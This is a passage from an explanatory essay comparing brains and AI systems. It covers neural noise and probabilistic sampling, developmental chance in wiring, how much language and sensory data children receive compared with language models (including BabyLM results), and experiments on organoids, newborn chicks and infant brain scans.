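For example, suppose a network has two neurons, where A represents "it is raining" and B represents "people outside are carrying umbrellas". The network should reproduce these probabilities: 50% that neither statement is true, 10% that only A's is true, 10% that only B's is true, and 30% that both are true.

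When B is off, the odds of rain are 10 to 50, or 0.2, and the logarithm is −1.61. When B is on, the odds are 30 to 10, or 3, and the logarithm is 1.10. Neuron A therefore needs a resting voltage of −1.61 and a synapse from B that adds 2.71. Neuron B needs the same two values because the probabilities are symmetrical.

Now let each spike keep its neuron on for 20 milliseconds. While B is off, A waits an average of 20/0.2 = 100 milliseconds before it spikes, so it is on for 20 milliseconds in every 120, or one sixth of the time. This matches the odds of 10 to 50. While B is on, A waits only 6.7 milliseconds on average and is on for 75% of the time, which matches the odds of 30 to 10. When both neurons run freely, the network moves between its four states as follows:

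| State | Visits per second | Average length of a visit | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 10 | 50 ms | 50% |
| Only A on | 20 | 5 ms | 10% |
| Only B on | 20 | 5 ms | 10% |
| Both on | 30 | 10 ms | 30% |

The shares equal the stated probabilities. Neuron A is on 40% of the time, so it spikes 20 times a second. If the person looks outside and sees umbrellas, input from the eyes holds B on, and A's rate rises to 37.5 spikes a second, which corresponds to a 75% chance of rain. If the person sees no umbrellas, the rate falls to about 8. Another neuron could get the chance of rain by counting A's spikes, although no part of the network calculates a percentage.

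The randomness is essential to this design. If A and B instead spiked whenever their voltage was above zero, a network that started with both neurons off would stay off forever, and one that started with both on would stay on. Randomness lets the network use its information about rain and umbrellas but adds none. All of that information is in the two numbers −1.61 and 2.71, which have to come from learning or inheritance.

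Sampling is also slow. In a fifth of a second, A would spike about seven times if there were umbrellas and once or twice if there were none, and chance could make the two cases hard to tell apart. Legenstein and Maass (2014), in *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference*, acknowledge that a network with one neuron per statement can't keep up with rapidly changing probabilities, but show that representing each statement with a group of neurons solves the problem. Pecevski, Buesing and Maass (2011), in *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling in Stochastic Networks*, extended the theory to more complicated relations, such as "explaining away". If people might be carrying umbrellas because of rain or strong sun, learning that it is sunny makes rain a less likely explanation.

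These results show what noisy neurons could do, but the evidence that brains do it is indirect. Buesing and colleagues simulated binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and perception switches between the two. Their network switched similarly, but they present the simulation as a demonstration, not a realistic model. Perception might also switch because the neurons that represent one picture tire, which requires no sampling. Their proof that the network samples exactly also depends on simplified neurons, and with more realistic synapses the network only approximated the right probabilities. *Cortical oscillations support sampling-based computations in spiking neural networks* (Korcsak-Gorzo, Müller and colleagues, 2022) connects the theory with brain waves.

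According to a related proposal, a synapse's response varies more when there has been less reliable evidence about how strong the synapse should be. The variation would signal uncertainty about the right strength, and the rest of the brain could use it to judge how confident to be. Rusakov and colleagues think the idea is worth testing but say nobody knows whether synapses do this.

### The case that noise is a cost

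The opposing view is that noise mostly gets in the way and the brain works around it, most simply by averaging. If 100 neurons carry the same signal, each with its own independent noise, adding their outputs makes the signal 100 times larger but the noise only 10 times larger (the square root of 100), so the signal is ten times clearer. If extra neurons are used partly for averaging, a larger brain could be more precise without knowing more. But neurons in the higher regions of the brain often share some of their noise, and averaging can't remove shared noise.

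Animals also devote substantial resources to reliable signals. A fly's light-sensing cells account for about 10% of the energy it uses at rest, and later stages of processing can't recover information that these cells lose. The connection between nerve and muscle is reliable because many unreliable release sites work together. When people combine evidence from two senses, they give more weight to the more reliable one, as we would expect if the brain works to reduce the effects of noise.

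Evolution may have left many synapses unreliable because making them reliable would waste energy. A neuron receives around 1,000 inputs but has only one output, so it has to discard most of the incoming information anyway. Rusakov and colleagues describe calculations in which a release probability of 0.2–0.8 transmits the most information for each release of transmitter, and experiments find probabilities in this range. The agreement suggests that synapses are noisy because this saves energy, rather than because thinking requires noise.

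Variation in the size of a synapse's response saves no transmitter, yet Rusakov and colleagues cite evidence that common excitatory synapses have a structure that maximises it. They suspect it serves a purpose that theorists have missed. But they also consider that synaptic noise may hardly matter, because the brain's circuits already amplify tiny disturbances and its computational shortcuts probably cause more errors.

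### Randomness in artificial networks

Engineers deliberately add randomness to artificial networks. Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Dropout resembles synaptic failure, but it silences a whole neuron for one step, while a failed synapse silences one connection for one spike. Rusakov and colleagues cite work from as early as 1993 that added noise to a network's weights during training.

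Language models are random at a different point. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In the umbrella example, this would be like calculating all four percentages and then making a single draw, whereas the two neurons produced the right frequencies without calculating any percentages.

Artificial networks can be random too. The Boltzmann machine, an artificial network from the 1980s, has units that switch on and off at random in much the same way, and Buesing and colleagues show that their spiking network can emulate any Boltzmann machine. A computer's random numbers usually come from a fixed procedure, so they are not random in the way that the movements of an ion channel are. But the simulations of stochastic resonance and sampling ran on ordinary computers and still showed the benefits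 of randomness.

The remaining differences are in timing and energy use. Synapses fail throughout life, while a typical artificial network has dropout only during training. Digital chips use energy to make every operation reliable, while neurons seem to save energy by tolerating failures. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency* claims that random release also helps a network learn new things without losing old ones. If so, engineers could copy random release. Randomness might help explain why a brain needs so little power, but it gives no reason to think that people have a kind of intelligence that machines can't have.

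### Chance in how a brain wires itself

Chance also affects how a brain grows, and its effects can last a lifetime. A growing fibre may reach one target or another depending on random events in and around the cell, so two animals with the same genes and upbringing can end up with different brains.

Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues linked such differences to behaviour in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (2020). They put fruit flies one at a time on a platform between two black stripes that the flies could see but not reach. The flies walked back and forth between the stripes, some in nearly straight lines and others along wandering paths. Each fly kept its style when the researchers tested it again days later.

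The differences did not come from the flies' genes. Inbred flies varied as much as others, and the offspring of the straightest walkers walked no straighter than the offspring of those that wandered most. The researchers examined visual neurons called dorsal cluster neurons, whose fibres cross to the other side of the brain and reach one of two areas there. Chance interactions between the cells determine which area each fibre reaches. Flies whose fibres were arranged less symmetrically walked straighter. The correlation between asymmetry and wandering was −0.67, so asymmetry accounted for almost half of the variation. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the correlation disappeared. Inducing asymmetry made flies better at orienting towards the stripes.

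A similar result for smell is weaker. Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025) gave genetically identical flies a choice between two unpleasant odours in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*. The responses of neurons early in the smell pathway explained about 20% of the variation in the flies' preferences. In a simulation, random differences at one set of synapses reproduced the pattern of responses, but the researchers did not establish what makes these synapses differ in real flies.

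Chance probably affects the details of wiring more than its main plan. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compared maps of fly brains and found that more than half of the connections in one did not reliably appear in another. Most of these were weak. The strong, dependable connections made up 7–16% of the total but contained 50–70% of the synapses. In mammals, *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome* found that the branching of nerve fibres to a muscle differed as much between the left and right sides of one animal as between two animals. The two sides have the same genes and presumably almost the same experience, so chance is the most likely cause.

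Genes can influence how much chance affects the development of neurons. Mellert, Williamson and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Control of Neurodevelopmental Robustness in Drosophila*, found that the shape of certain fly neurons varied more in some strains than in others, and also depended on temperature. *Midbrain Tet1 dosage defines inter-individual binge-eating susceptibility* reports that reducing the activity of a single gene allowed chance differences in the wiring of the brain's reward system, and that genetically identical animals then differed in their tendency to binge-eat.

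Chance can also work through experience. Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, tested thousands of flies from 90 genetic backgrounds in small Y-shaped mazes. One group received a mild shock whenever they entered a green arm. On average, these flies learned to avoid green, spending 23% of their time there compared with 30% for flies that received no shocks. Learning also changed the pattern of differences between genetically identical flies raised in the same conditions and tested at the same moment. Each choice a fly makes affects what it experiences next, so a small difference at the start can grow. Some of what a learner gains from data may therefore depend on which data it encounters by chance.

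Developmental chance is a third source of differences between people, separate from genes and experience. Mitchell (2022) argues in *Developmental noise is an overlooked contributor to innate variation in psychological traits* that psychologists should treat it this way. A trait can be innate without being inherited, because chance can shape the brain before birth.

Studies of people rarely separate chance from experience. They compare twins and attribute differences between identical twins who grow up together to the "nonshared environment." *Nonshared environment* explains that this category contains everything left over after genes and the shared home, including biological noise inside the body. Three decades of research have not found systematic causes in the twins' separate experiences, at least for mental illness. Molenaar, Boomsma and Dolan also noted, in *A third source of developmental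 differences*, that chance is mixed with experience within families.

Twin studies can still set a limit on how much chance contributes to intelligence. *Interdisciplinary Approach to Biological and Health Implications in Selected Professional Competences* summarises research by Wilson in which identical twins' scores on tests of mental development correlated at 0.66 at three months and 0.85 at six years. On the usual interpretation, about 15% of the variation at six comes from things the twins did not share. That 15% includes separate experiences and test errors as well as developmental chance, so chance could explain some of the difference in scores between two children, but not most of it.

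*Brain wiring economics, network organisation and population-level genomics* describes simulations of brain networks growing under a penalty for long connections. The penalty was weaker for people with a higher genetic propensity for cognitive ability, which made their simulated networks more random and more efficient. The effect was small, and the researchers measured randomness in the simulations without observing it in brains as they grew.

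## How much data a person learns from

Anyone who thinks people learn their intelligence from data has to say how much data a person gets. The amount is clearest for language, because researchers can record the speech around a child and count the words.

### The gap in words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that children hear between about 100,000 and one million words a month, depending on how much people talk around them. That adds up to between 6 million and 60 million words by the age of five. Someone who later reads two or three books a week takes in about 10 million more words a year, so a keen reader may have met 400 million words by the age of 20. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on 500 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many.

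More recent models train on even more. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts the usual amount at 1–10 trillion words and a child's input during early development at 10–100 million, so a large model trains on 10,000 to 1 million times as many words as a young child hears. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. A person who heard a million words a month would hear about 1.1 trillion words in that time.

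A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little data to reach a given level of skill. Frank points out that even a child who has heard few words can learn the rules of a new board game at school. When he wrote, language models trained on a human-sized amount of text produced at best incoherent continuations and couldn't pick up a new task from a few examples. Learning from a few examples still seems to take a great deal of training text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the circuits that let a network learn from examples in its prompt formed only after 2.5–5 billion tokens. Frank's keen reader has encountered less than a sixth of that by the age of 20.

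Frank offers three explanations, which could all be partly right:

- **Prior structure.** Evolution may have given infants core knowledge of the kind Spelke proposes, or a brain organised to acquire such knowledge quickly.
- **Several senses.** Children see, hear, touch, taste and smell the things people talk about, while a language model has to work out what the world is like mainly from text.
- **Social interaction.** Children take part in conversations with people who simplify their speech and respond to what the child does.

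Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute argues that children learn quickly because of how they use information, not how much they receive. They crawl towards new toys, put things in their mouths and point at what interests them, so they partly choose their own data.

Frank also warns that some of the gap may come from unequal tests. Researchers often give language models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a real gap, because adults pass most of the tests given to models after exposure to far less language.

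### Networks trained on what children heard

A direct way to study the gap is to train a network on the words that children heard. Feng, Tan and Frank used BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras that children aged 6 to 36 months wore at home. They took transcripts from 20 English-speaking families. The transcripts ranged from about 1,000 to about 725,000 tokens per family and totaled 2.8 million.

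The researchers trained separate networks on each family's transcript, then on mixtures of 2, 5, 10 and 20 families cut to the length of the longest transcript, and then on the full data. They used two sizes of GPT-2, which learns to predict the next word, and two sizes of GPT-BERT, which also learns to fill in missing words. They repeated every experiment five times from different random starting points.

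The table compares networks trained on one family (142,000 tokens on average) with those trained on all 20. In the grammar test, the network picks the correct one of two similar sentences, and in the world-knowledge test, it picks the more plausible of two situations, so guessing scores 50% on both. Word similarity measures how well the network's similarities between words match people's, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

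| Network | Grammar | Word similarity | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 55% → 67% | 0.05 → 0.15 | 50% → 50% |
| GPT-2, 39 million parameters | 56% → 63% | 0.03 → 0.13 | 50% → 50% |
| GPT-BERT, 119 million parameters | 58% → 67% | 0.04 → 0.17 | 50% → 50% |
| GPT-BERT, 30 million parameters | 57% → 64% | 0.05 → 0.09 | 50% → 50% |

Training the networks on twenty times as many words raised their grammar scores by up to 12 percentage points but did not measurably improve their knowledge of the world. Scores on a fourth test, of whether a network applies a category's properties to the kinds of things in it, also stayed within a percentage point of chance.

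The networks could learn more from other text. When the researchers trained them on 10–200 million words of child–adult conversation written by the language model GPT-4, all four scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of words. Feng, Tan and Frank suggest that conversation at home may contain too little about the wider world, and that books and experiences outside the home may supply the rest.

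The transcripts also contain only a small part of what the children heard. At Frank's upper rate, the longest transcript equals less than a month of speech, and all 20 together equal about three months. The networks were therefore trained on far fewer words than a typical three-year-old has heard, and their scores don't show what they could learn from a child's full input.

The content of the speech mattered as well as the amount. Networks trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. Mixing speech from several families gave no consistent advantage when the total amount stayed the same. For the larger GPT-2, the grammar score was 58% with the longest transcript, 60% with two families and 57% with all 20. The researchers compared 175 features of the transcripts. The better predictors of a network's scores included the variety of grammatical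 patterns and the amount of speech from both caregiver and child.

They also tested whether the networks could predict when children learn particular words. Children might be expected to learn a word early if a network can predict it easily, but none of the networks did better than a simple calculation based mainly on how often the word occurs.

Children might still learn quickly because adults speak to them in an especially helpful way. To test this, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained GPT-2 on three kinds of text, about 29 million words of each. The network scored 78% on grammar after training on real conversations with children, 79% after invented ones, and 82% after a mixture of speech, subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. Ordering the conversations by the child's age, so that the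 language became more complex, made almost no difference.

They conclude that children's advantage comes from learning more efficiently, not from better data. But the experiment covers only the words. A transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, gaze and any object they are holding, all of which could make the same sentence more useful to a child.

### The BabyLM competition

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has limited the amount of data and let researchers change the learner. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children hear about 2–7 million words a year, or 24–84 million by the age of 12. The organisers rounded this up to a limit of 100 million words and added a smaller category with 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years.

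The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, and a network gets a pair right when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The table shows some results from the first two years, though the test items varied slightly between years.

| Network | Training text | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, an ordinary network for comparison (2023) | 100 million words | 75% |
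| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 10 million words | 80% |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 100 million words | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 100 million words | 86% |
| Llama 2, a large language model | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| People | | about 89% |

ELC-BERT and OPT-125M trained on the same 100 million words, so the ten-point difference between their scores comes from how they learn. ELC-BERT scored slightly higher than Llama 2, which trained on about 20,000 times as much text. A network can evidently learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a person learns from, although the close scores suggest that this grammar test can't measure most of what Llama 2 gained from its additional text.

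Other tests do show a difference. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that most entries scored near chance on world knowledge, and the best reached 58.4%. In 2025, the networks began to improve at forming the past tense of made-up verbs only after their first 10–50 million words. Charpentier and colleagues also describe an experiment in which networks trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker broke the unspoken rules of conversation, such as being relevant.

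The competition also roughly tested each of Frank's explanations. Some teams gave their networks built-in biases based on linguistics, a simple form of prior structure. In 2024, this approach was associated with scores about seven points lower, while new training goals and network designs were associated with scores about four points higher. The teams classified their own entries, and the analysis doesn't show which linguistic ideas failed, so the result is evidence against these particular biases, not against inherited structure in general.

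Adding images didn't help much either. In 2024, three teams entered networks that learned from images as well as text, and none beat the organisers' own models. Mueller and colleagues suggest that such networks often use only one of the two sources.

In 2025 the organisers let a larger language model act as a teacher, to stand in for social interaction. In the winning entry, the small network continued a story and the teacher rewarded it for coherence, readability and creativity. The small network scored 54.4 on the combined language tests, compared with 54.1 for the organisers' own interactive model and 63.0 for the best text-only model. Such a teacher is a poor substitute for a parent because it only reads and writes, so it can't see what the child is looking at.

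In the same year, no new text-only entry in the 100-million-word category beat the organisers' models, which used the design of the 2024 winner. For its fourth edition, in 2026, BabyLM merged the image and interaction categories into the main ones and added a category covering English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on the new category's leaderboard was 80.75% in early May. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, later improved on their own starting model by 11 points, partly by using text that a large language model had summarised and translated.

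Such methods make the word limit less meaningful, because a summary by a large model reflects what that model learned from a much larger training set. A network trained on 100 million words of such text may benefit indirectly from trillions of words. Children benefit similarly when adults pass on what they have learned, but no parent has read trillions of words.

### Objections to the comparison

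Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) argue in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* that BabyLM and similar experiments reveal less about children than they appear to.

Bazin and colleagues first object to repeated training passes. A network trained on 100 million words for ten passes processes a billion words and gets each sentence ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The first two competitions set no limit on repetition. The organisers argued that people also remember and replay some of their experience, but Bazin and colleagues think this assumption needs more justification. In 2025, the organisers limited training to ten passes in total, acknowledging that dozens or hundreds of repetitions were implausible for a child.

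The training texts are also unlike a child's experience, and researchers disagree about what a realistic mixture would be. Transcribed speech made up about 19% of the 2024 winner's training text but 75% of the text in another study. The winner of the small category in 2025 used no speech directed at children. Even the standard archive of conversations with children includes many of the children's own sentences, so a network trained on it learns from what children say as well as what they hear.

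The tests may also make the networks look better than they are. A person can judge whether a single sentence is acceptable, while a network only has to pick the better of two. The human score of 89% is an average for individuals who each judged 335 pairs. In the study that introduced the test, combining several people's answers gave a score of 96%, which widens the gap between people and the best small networks. The most successful networks also learn partly by filling in missing words from the words on both sides, but a listener hears words in order. The best network in the survey that only predicted the next word scored 75%.

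Networks have even more trouble with the rarer constructions that matter most in the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on 10 million words beat chance on these, but averaged only 65%. On forming questions, they beat chance by only a small margin, and training on 50 million words did not widen it. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the experiments have not shown that a learner without language-specific biases can acquire grammar as children do, but have not ruled it out.

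Bazin and colleagues also argue that if these networks learned as children do, more realistic input should improve them. But making the text more like a child's experience had no consistent effect. GPT-2 reached the same score after 4.3 million words of conversations with children as after 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. However, speech directed at children may not be essential for children either. Among the Tsimane, who live by foraging and farming in Bolivia, adults address little speech to young children, who still learn to talk. Bazin and colleagues accept that this point is open, but reply that the proportion of speech in the text should still matter because young children's language comes entirely from speech.

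### Counting what the senses take in

People get far less data than language models if we count words, but they may get far more if we count everything that reaches the senses. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. A child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The two optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, and LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second, which gives a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes. He compared this with about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text for the models.

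The estimate depends heavily on where in the nervous system we measure. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts with the eye's light-sensitive cells. If 130 million cells each send one bit ten times a second, vision supplies 153 petabytes over 30 years, compared with 4.7 for touch and less than 0.2 for hearing. Commenters objected that the eye discards most of this information before it reaches the brain. They put the optic nerves' capacity at 1–10 million bits a second, whereas LeCun's assumption implies 160 million.

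Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimated the speed of human thought and action from behaviour. A fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. They found similar rates for other skilled activities and argued that human thought and action generally run at about this speed.

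The table applies these rates to LeCun's four-year-old and compares the totals with 10 trillion tokens of language model training text, which is 50 terabytes (0.05 petabytes) at five bytes a token.

| What we count | Bits per second | Total by age four | Compared with the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals from light-sensitive cells | 1.3 billion | 9.4 petabytes | 190 times as much |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's assumption | 160 million | 1.2 petabytes | 23 times as much |
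| Optic nerves, commenters' higher figure | 10 million | 72 terabytes | 1.4 times as much |
| Optic nerves, commenters' lower figure | 1 million | 7.2 terabytes | one seventh |
| Words heard, at Frank's upper rate | 33 | 240 megabytes | one 200,000th |
| Information in behaviour | 10 | 72 megabytes | one 700,000th |

The largest and smallest totals differ by a factor of about 130 million, so a child can seem far more or far less sample-efficient than a machine, depending on the unit we choose.

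The choice of rate also affects how experience compares with inheritance. At 10 million bits a second, the optic nerves take ten minutes to deliver as much as the genome's 6 billion bits. At 10 bits a second, a person awake for 16 hours a day would need about 28 years to take in that much.

We want to know how much of the incoming information changes what the brain can do later, and neither rate measures this. The optic nerves carry a lot of repetition, and a second look at the same wall teaches a child almost nothing. Text contains less repetition because writers have already selected what seemed worth recording. The figure of 10 bits a second may be too low, because it describes what a person does from moment to moment, and the brain may learn from much that it never acts on.

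In the forum post's estimate, vision supplies 153 of 159 petabytes, so someone blind from birth would lose 96% of the data. Mueller and colleagues note that blind children still learn language largely without difficulty, although a loss that large should severely damage most abilities if learning depended on the volume of sensory data. However, they also cite studies that link sight to faster language learning, and children in general learn words for things they can see earlier than abstract words.

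Sight therefore seems to help with language, but much less than its share of the bytes would suggest. Blind children still hear and touch the world, and they can learn about visible things from sighted people. The comparison shows that children don't need most of the bytes to learn language, but it doesn't show that they could learn it without any senses.

### Learning from a child's camera

Researchers have also trained networks on samples of what children saw. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a fairly ordinary network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking time. They trained the network to match what the camera showed with the words people were saying at that moment. When given a word and four pictures,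 it chose the right picture 62% of the time across 22 kinds of thing, compared with 25% for guessing.

The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or of how words refer to things, so one child's experience contains enough information for a general learner to connect some words with their meanings. But the researchers gave it written transcripts, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. The test pictures came from the same child's recordings. The words mostly named visible things, and learning such names is a small part of learning a language.

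In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on vision alone, using 200 hours of unlabelled video from one child. Across a range of visual tasks, the best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. These networks learned broad categories and could locate objects in a scene. Other networks could fill in the rough outline, colour and texture of a partly hidden object but struggled with fine detail. Recordings from two other children gave similar results.

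Bria Long and colleagues, who collected the BabyView recordings, then trained vision networks on 868 hours of video from 31 children. The networks improved with more video but still performed much worse than networks trained on carefully selected images. This makes it less likely that Orhan and Lake's networks fell short only because they were trained on so few hours of video.

In a different experiment, which Feng, Goodman and Frank cite, networks trained on video from infants learned better when they saw the recordings in order of the infants' ages than in reverse. Order made almost no difference for text. Starting with a young baby's limited view of the world may therefore help networks learn vision, even though starting with simple sentences does little to help them learn language, at least for the networks researchers have tried.

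All these networks learned from recordings of what someone else chose to do. A child can push a box aside to see what is behind it, but a network's training data includes that view only if the child in the recording moved the box. The experiments therefore set a minimum for what a child could learn from these scenes with a general learning method.

### Inherited knowledge or a better learner

Some children hear only about 6 million words before they are five. If they still learn to speak fluently and follow the rules of a new game, people's command of language cannot come from hearing enormous amounts of it. Something about the child, or the rest of the child's experience, must make each word more useful.

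Inherited knowledge could help a person learn from less data, and so could a learning rule that gets more out of each sentence. In the BabyLM competition, ELC-BERT, which has no built-in grammar, scored ten points higher than an ordinary network trained on the same text. In another test, researchers gave networks examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, then checked which rule the networks had adopted. According to Warstadt and colleagues, earlier networks needed more than a billion words before they preferred the grammatical rule, while ELC-BERT preferred it after 100 million. Bazin and colleagues point out that most entries in the competition still preferred the superficial rule.

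Nobody knows how much better learning rules could get, so the failures of current networks are weak evidence about what a general learner could do. But if a network without built-in grammar heard 6–60 million words once and then matched a five-year-old's command of language, that would show that learning a language doesn't require inherited knowledge of grammar, though children might still have it. No network has come close.

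The brain's size may also help, since it has far more synapses than any of these small networks has parameters, and a larger learner might learn more from the same experience. The gap in words isn't enough to distinguish this advantage from a better learning rule or inherited knowledge.

Byrnes and Cannell accept that the brain would also inherit a learning rule, but a general rule should make a child efficient at learning almost anything regular. If Chomsky is right about language, children should be especially good at learning human grammars, and no better than other efficient learners at learning invented systems with equally regular rules that are unlike those of any language.

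Frank's observation that children quickly master new games and devices fits a general learning advantage better than one limited to language. But children who can learn a board game have already spent years among objects, people and rules, and they may also have inherited expectations about all three. A language model that learns a new game from its prompt has also had long training beforehand. A fair comparison of learning rules would have to start both learners with the same knowledge, which is difficult while researchers disagree about how much knowledge infants already have.

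## What brains can do before experience, and what experience changes

To compare people's learning with a machine's, we need to know what a brain has before it starts to learn. Researchers study this by withholding experience to see which abilities appear anyway, and by altering experience to see which abilities change. Both methods have produced striking results, but people on each side of the debate tend to cite only those that support their view.

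### Tissue that has never sensed anything

Neurons in the adult cortex often fire in a particular order during a short burst of activity, and many neuroscientists think these sequences carry information. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues (2025) looked for sequences in brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. An organoid has no eyes, ears or body, so its activity can't reflect anything it has sensed.

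The researchers placed eight human organoids on recording chips and identified the spikes of 1,048 neurons. The activity came in bursts of several hundred milliseconds, separated by up to several seconds of quiet. On average, 28% of the neurons fired at least twice in every burst. These "backbone" neurons reached their peaks in much the same order each time, and the timing was more precise for those that fired early than for those that fired late. The order disappeared when the researchers shuffled the spikes while preserving each neuron's average rate and the overall shape of the bursts.

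Experiments on mouse tissue suggest that the order depends on the layout the tissue grows. Nine mouse organoids and six slices of cortex from young mice also had ordered sequences. In eight flat cultures, the backbone neurons all fired together at the peak of the burst. Researchers make these cultures by separating the cells of a mouse's cortex and letting them reconnect on a dish, which destroys the original layout. The slices are weaker evidence than the organoids that the order arises before experience. At least one slice came from a 13-day-old mouse, which already had some experience of touch because mice start to explore with their whiskers at about 10–12 days.

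Van der Molen and colleagues conclude that an architecture laid down during development constrains the sequences. The university's press release, UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), goes much further and suggests that the human brain has built-in instructions for navigating and interacting with the world. The experiment doesn't show this, because the sequences had no connection to places, objects or actions, and an organoid lacks the anatomy and mature cells of a real brain. The result supports the idea that the brain inherits a tendency to produce ordered activity, which learning might later use.

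A zebrafish study that van der Molen and colleagues cite comes closer to showing an inherited skill. Researchers used a drug to block all activity in the nervous systems of developing larvae, and this did not alter one visual behaviour that involves moving the eyes. Genes and chemical signals must have wired the circuit without experience or even the neurons' own firing. However, the behaviour is simple, and a larval zebrafish has a tiny brain.

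### Chicks raised with a single object

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch and don't need a parent, so researchers can control everything the chicks see. Justin Wood of Indiana University hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Young chicks imprint on a conspicuous object they see early in life, which means they become attached to it and try to stay near it.

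In the second week, Wood showed each chick its own object on one screen and a new object on the other. The chick's object appeared from the familiar range of angles or from one of 11 new ranges. The chicks recognised it from every range, even when its pixels differed more from the views they had seen than the new object's did. Wood concluded in 2013 that machinery for recognising objects is an inherent feature of the newborn brain.

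He has since revised that conclusion. For *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lalit Pandey, Wood and two colleagues rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine and recorded what a virtual animal would see as it moved around. They trained networks on these images without labels, then fitted a simple readout to each network's output. They tested whether the readout could tell the two objects apart when they were shown from angles left out of the fitting, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

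| Network | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 4 layers, learning from the order of views | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers, learning from single images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Convolutional, 34 layers, learning from single images | 76.1% | about 80% |

The four-layer network started with almost no ability and learned the task from one object in a white room. The 34-layer network did well before training, because convolution builds in assumptions about how images are organised. Built-in structure and learning could therefore substitute for each other. Transformers, which lack those assumptions, also learned the task when they trained on the order of views.

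The comparison somewhat favors the networks, because the readout was trained on labelled pictures of both objects at 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, while the chicks had no labels and had seen one object from one range. But the networks still did better than chance when the readout was trained on only one range. In a stricter test without labels, most of the networks that learned from the order of views could tell the familiar object from the new one. These networks also tended to do worse at the same angles as the chicks.

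Pandey and colleagues argue that the chick's visual world is richer than it looks. If each tenth of a second counts as one image, a newborn that sleeps half the time sees about three million images in its first week. The networks trained on at most 80,000, or about four hours' worth at that rate. Seeing one object from many positions apparently gives a general learner enough to learn from.

This shows that chicks don't need inborn knowledge of objects to pass Wood's test, but they may still have it. The networks' task was also easier in one respect, because they received a ready-made stream of images and did not have to control a body. In the earlier study *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), virtual agents had to move around the simulated chambers. They learned to stay near their object but were far worse than chicks at recognising it from new angles.

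Chicks also need the right kind of experience. According to Pandey and colleagues, a chick raised with an object that moves too fast forms a distorted idea of it, and one raised with an object that moves jerkily fails even simple tests of colour and shape. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised a virtual object that had surfaces but not a line drawing of the same object. A chick's brain seems to come prepared for a world of solid things that move smoothly, but not with knowledge of the objects themselves.

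### Object categories at two months

Researchers can't control everything a human baby sees, so they scan infants as early as they can. Cliona O'Doherty and colleagues scanned 130 awake two-month-olds while the babies looked at pictures from 12 categories, according to ReachMD's *fMRI and AI Show Category-Specific Infant Brain Responses at 2 Months* (2026). They used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Different categories produced different patterns in the part of the visual cortex that supports recognition.

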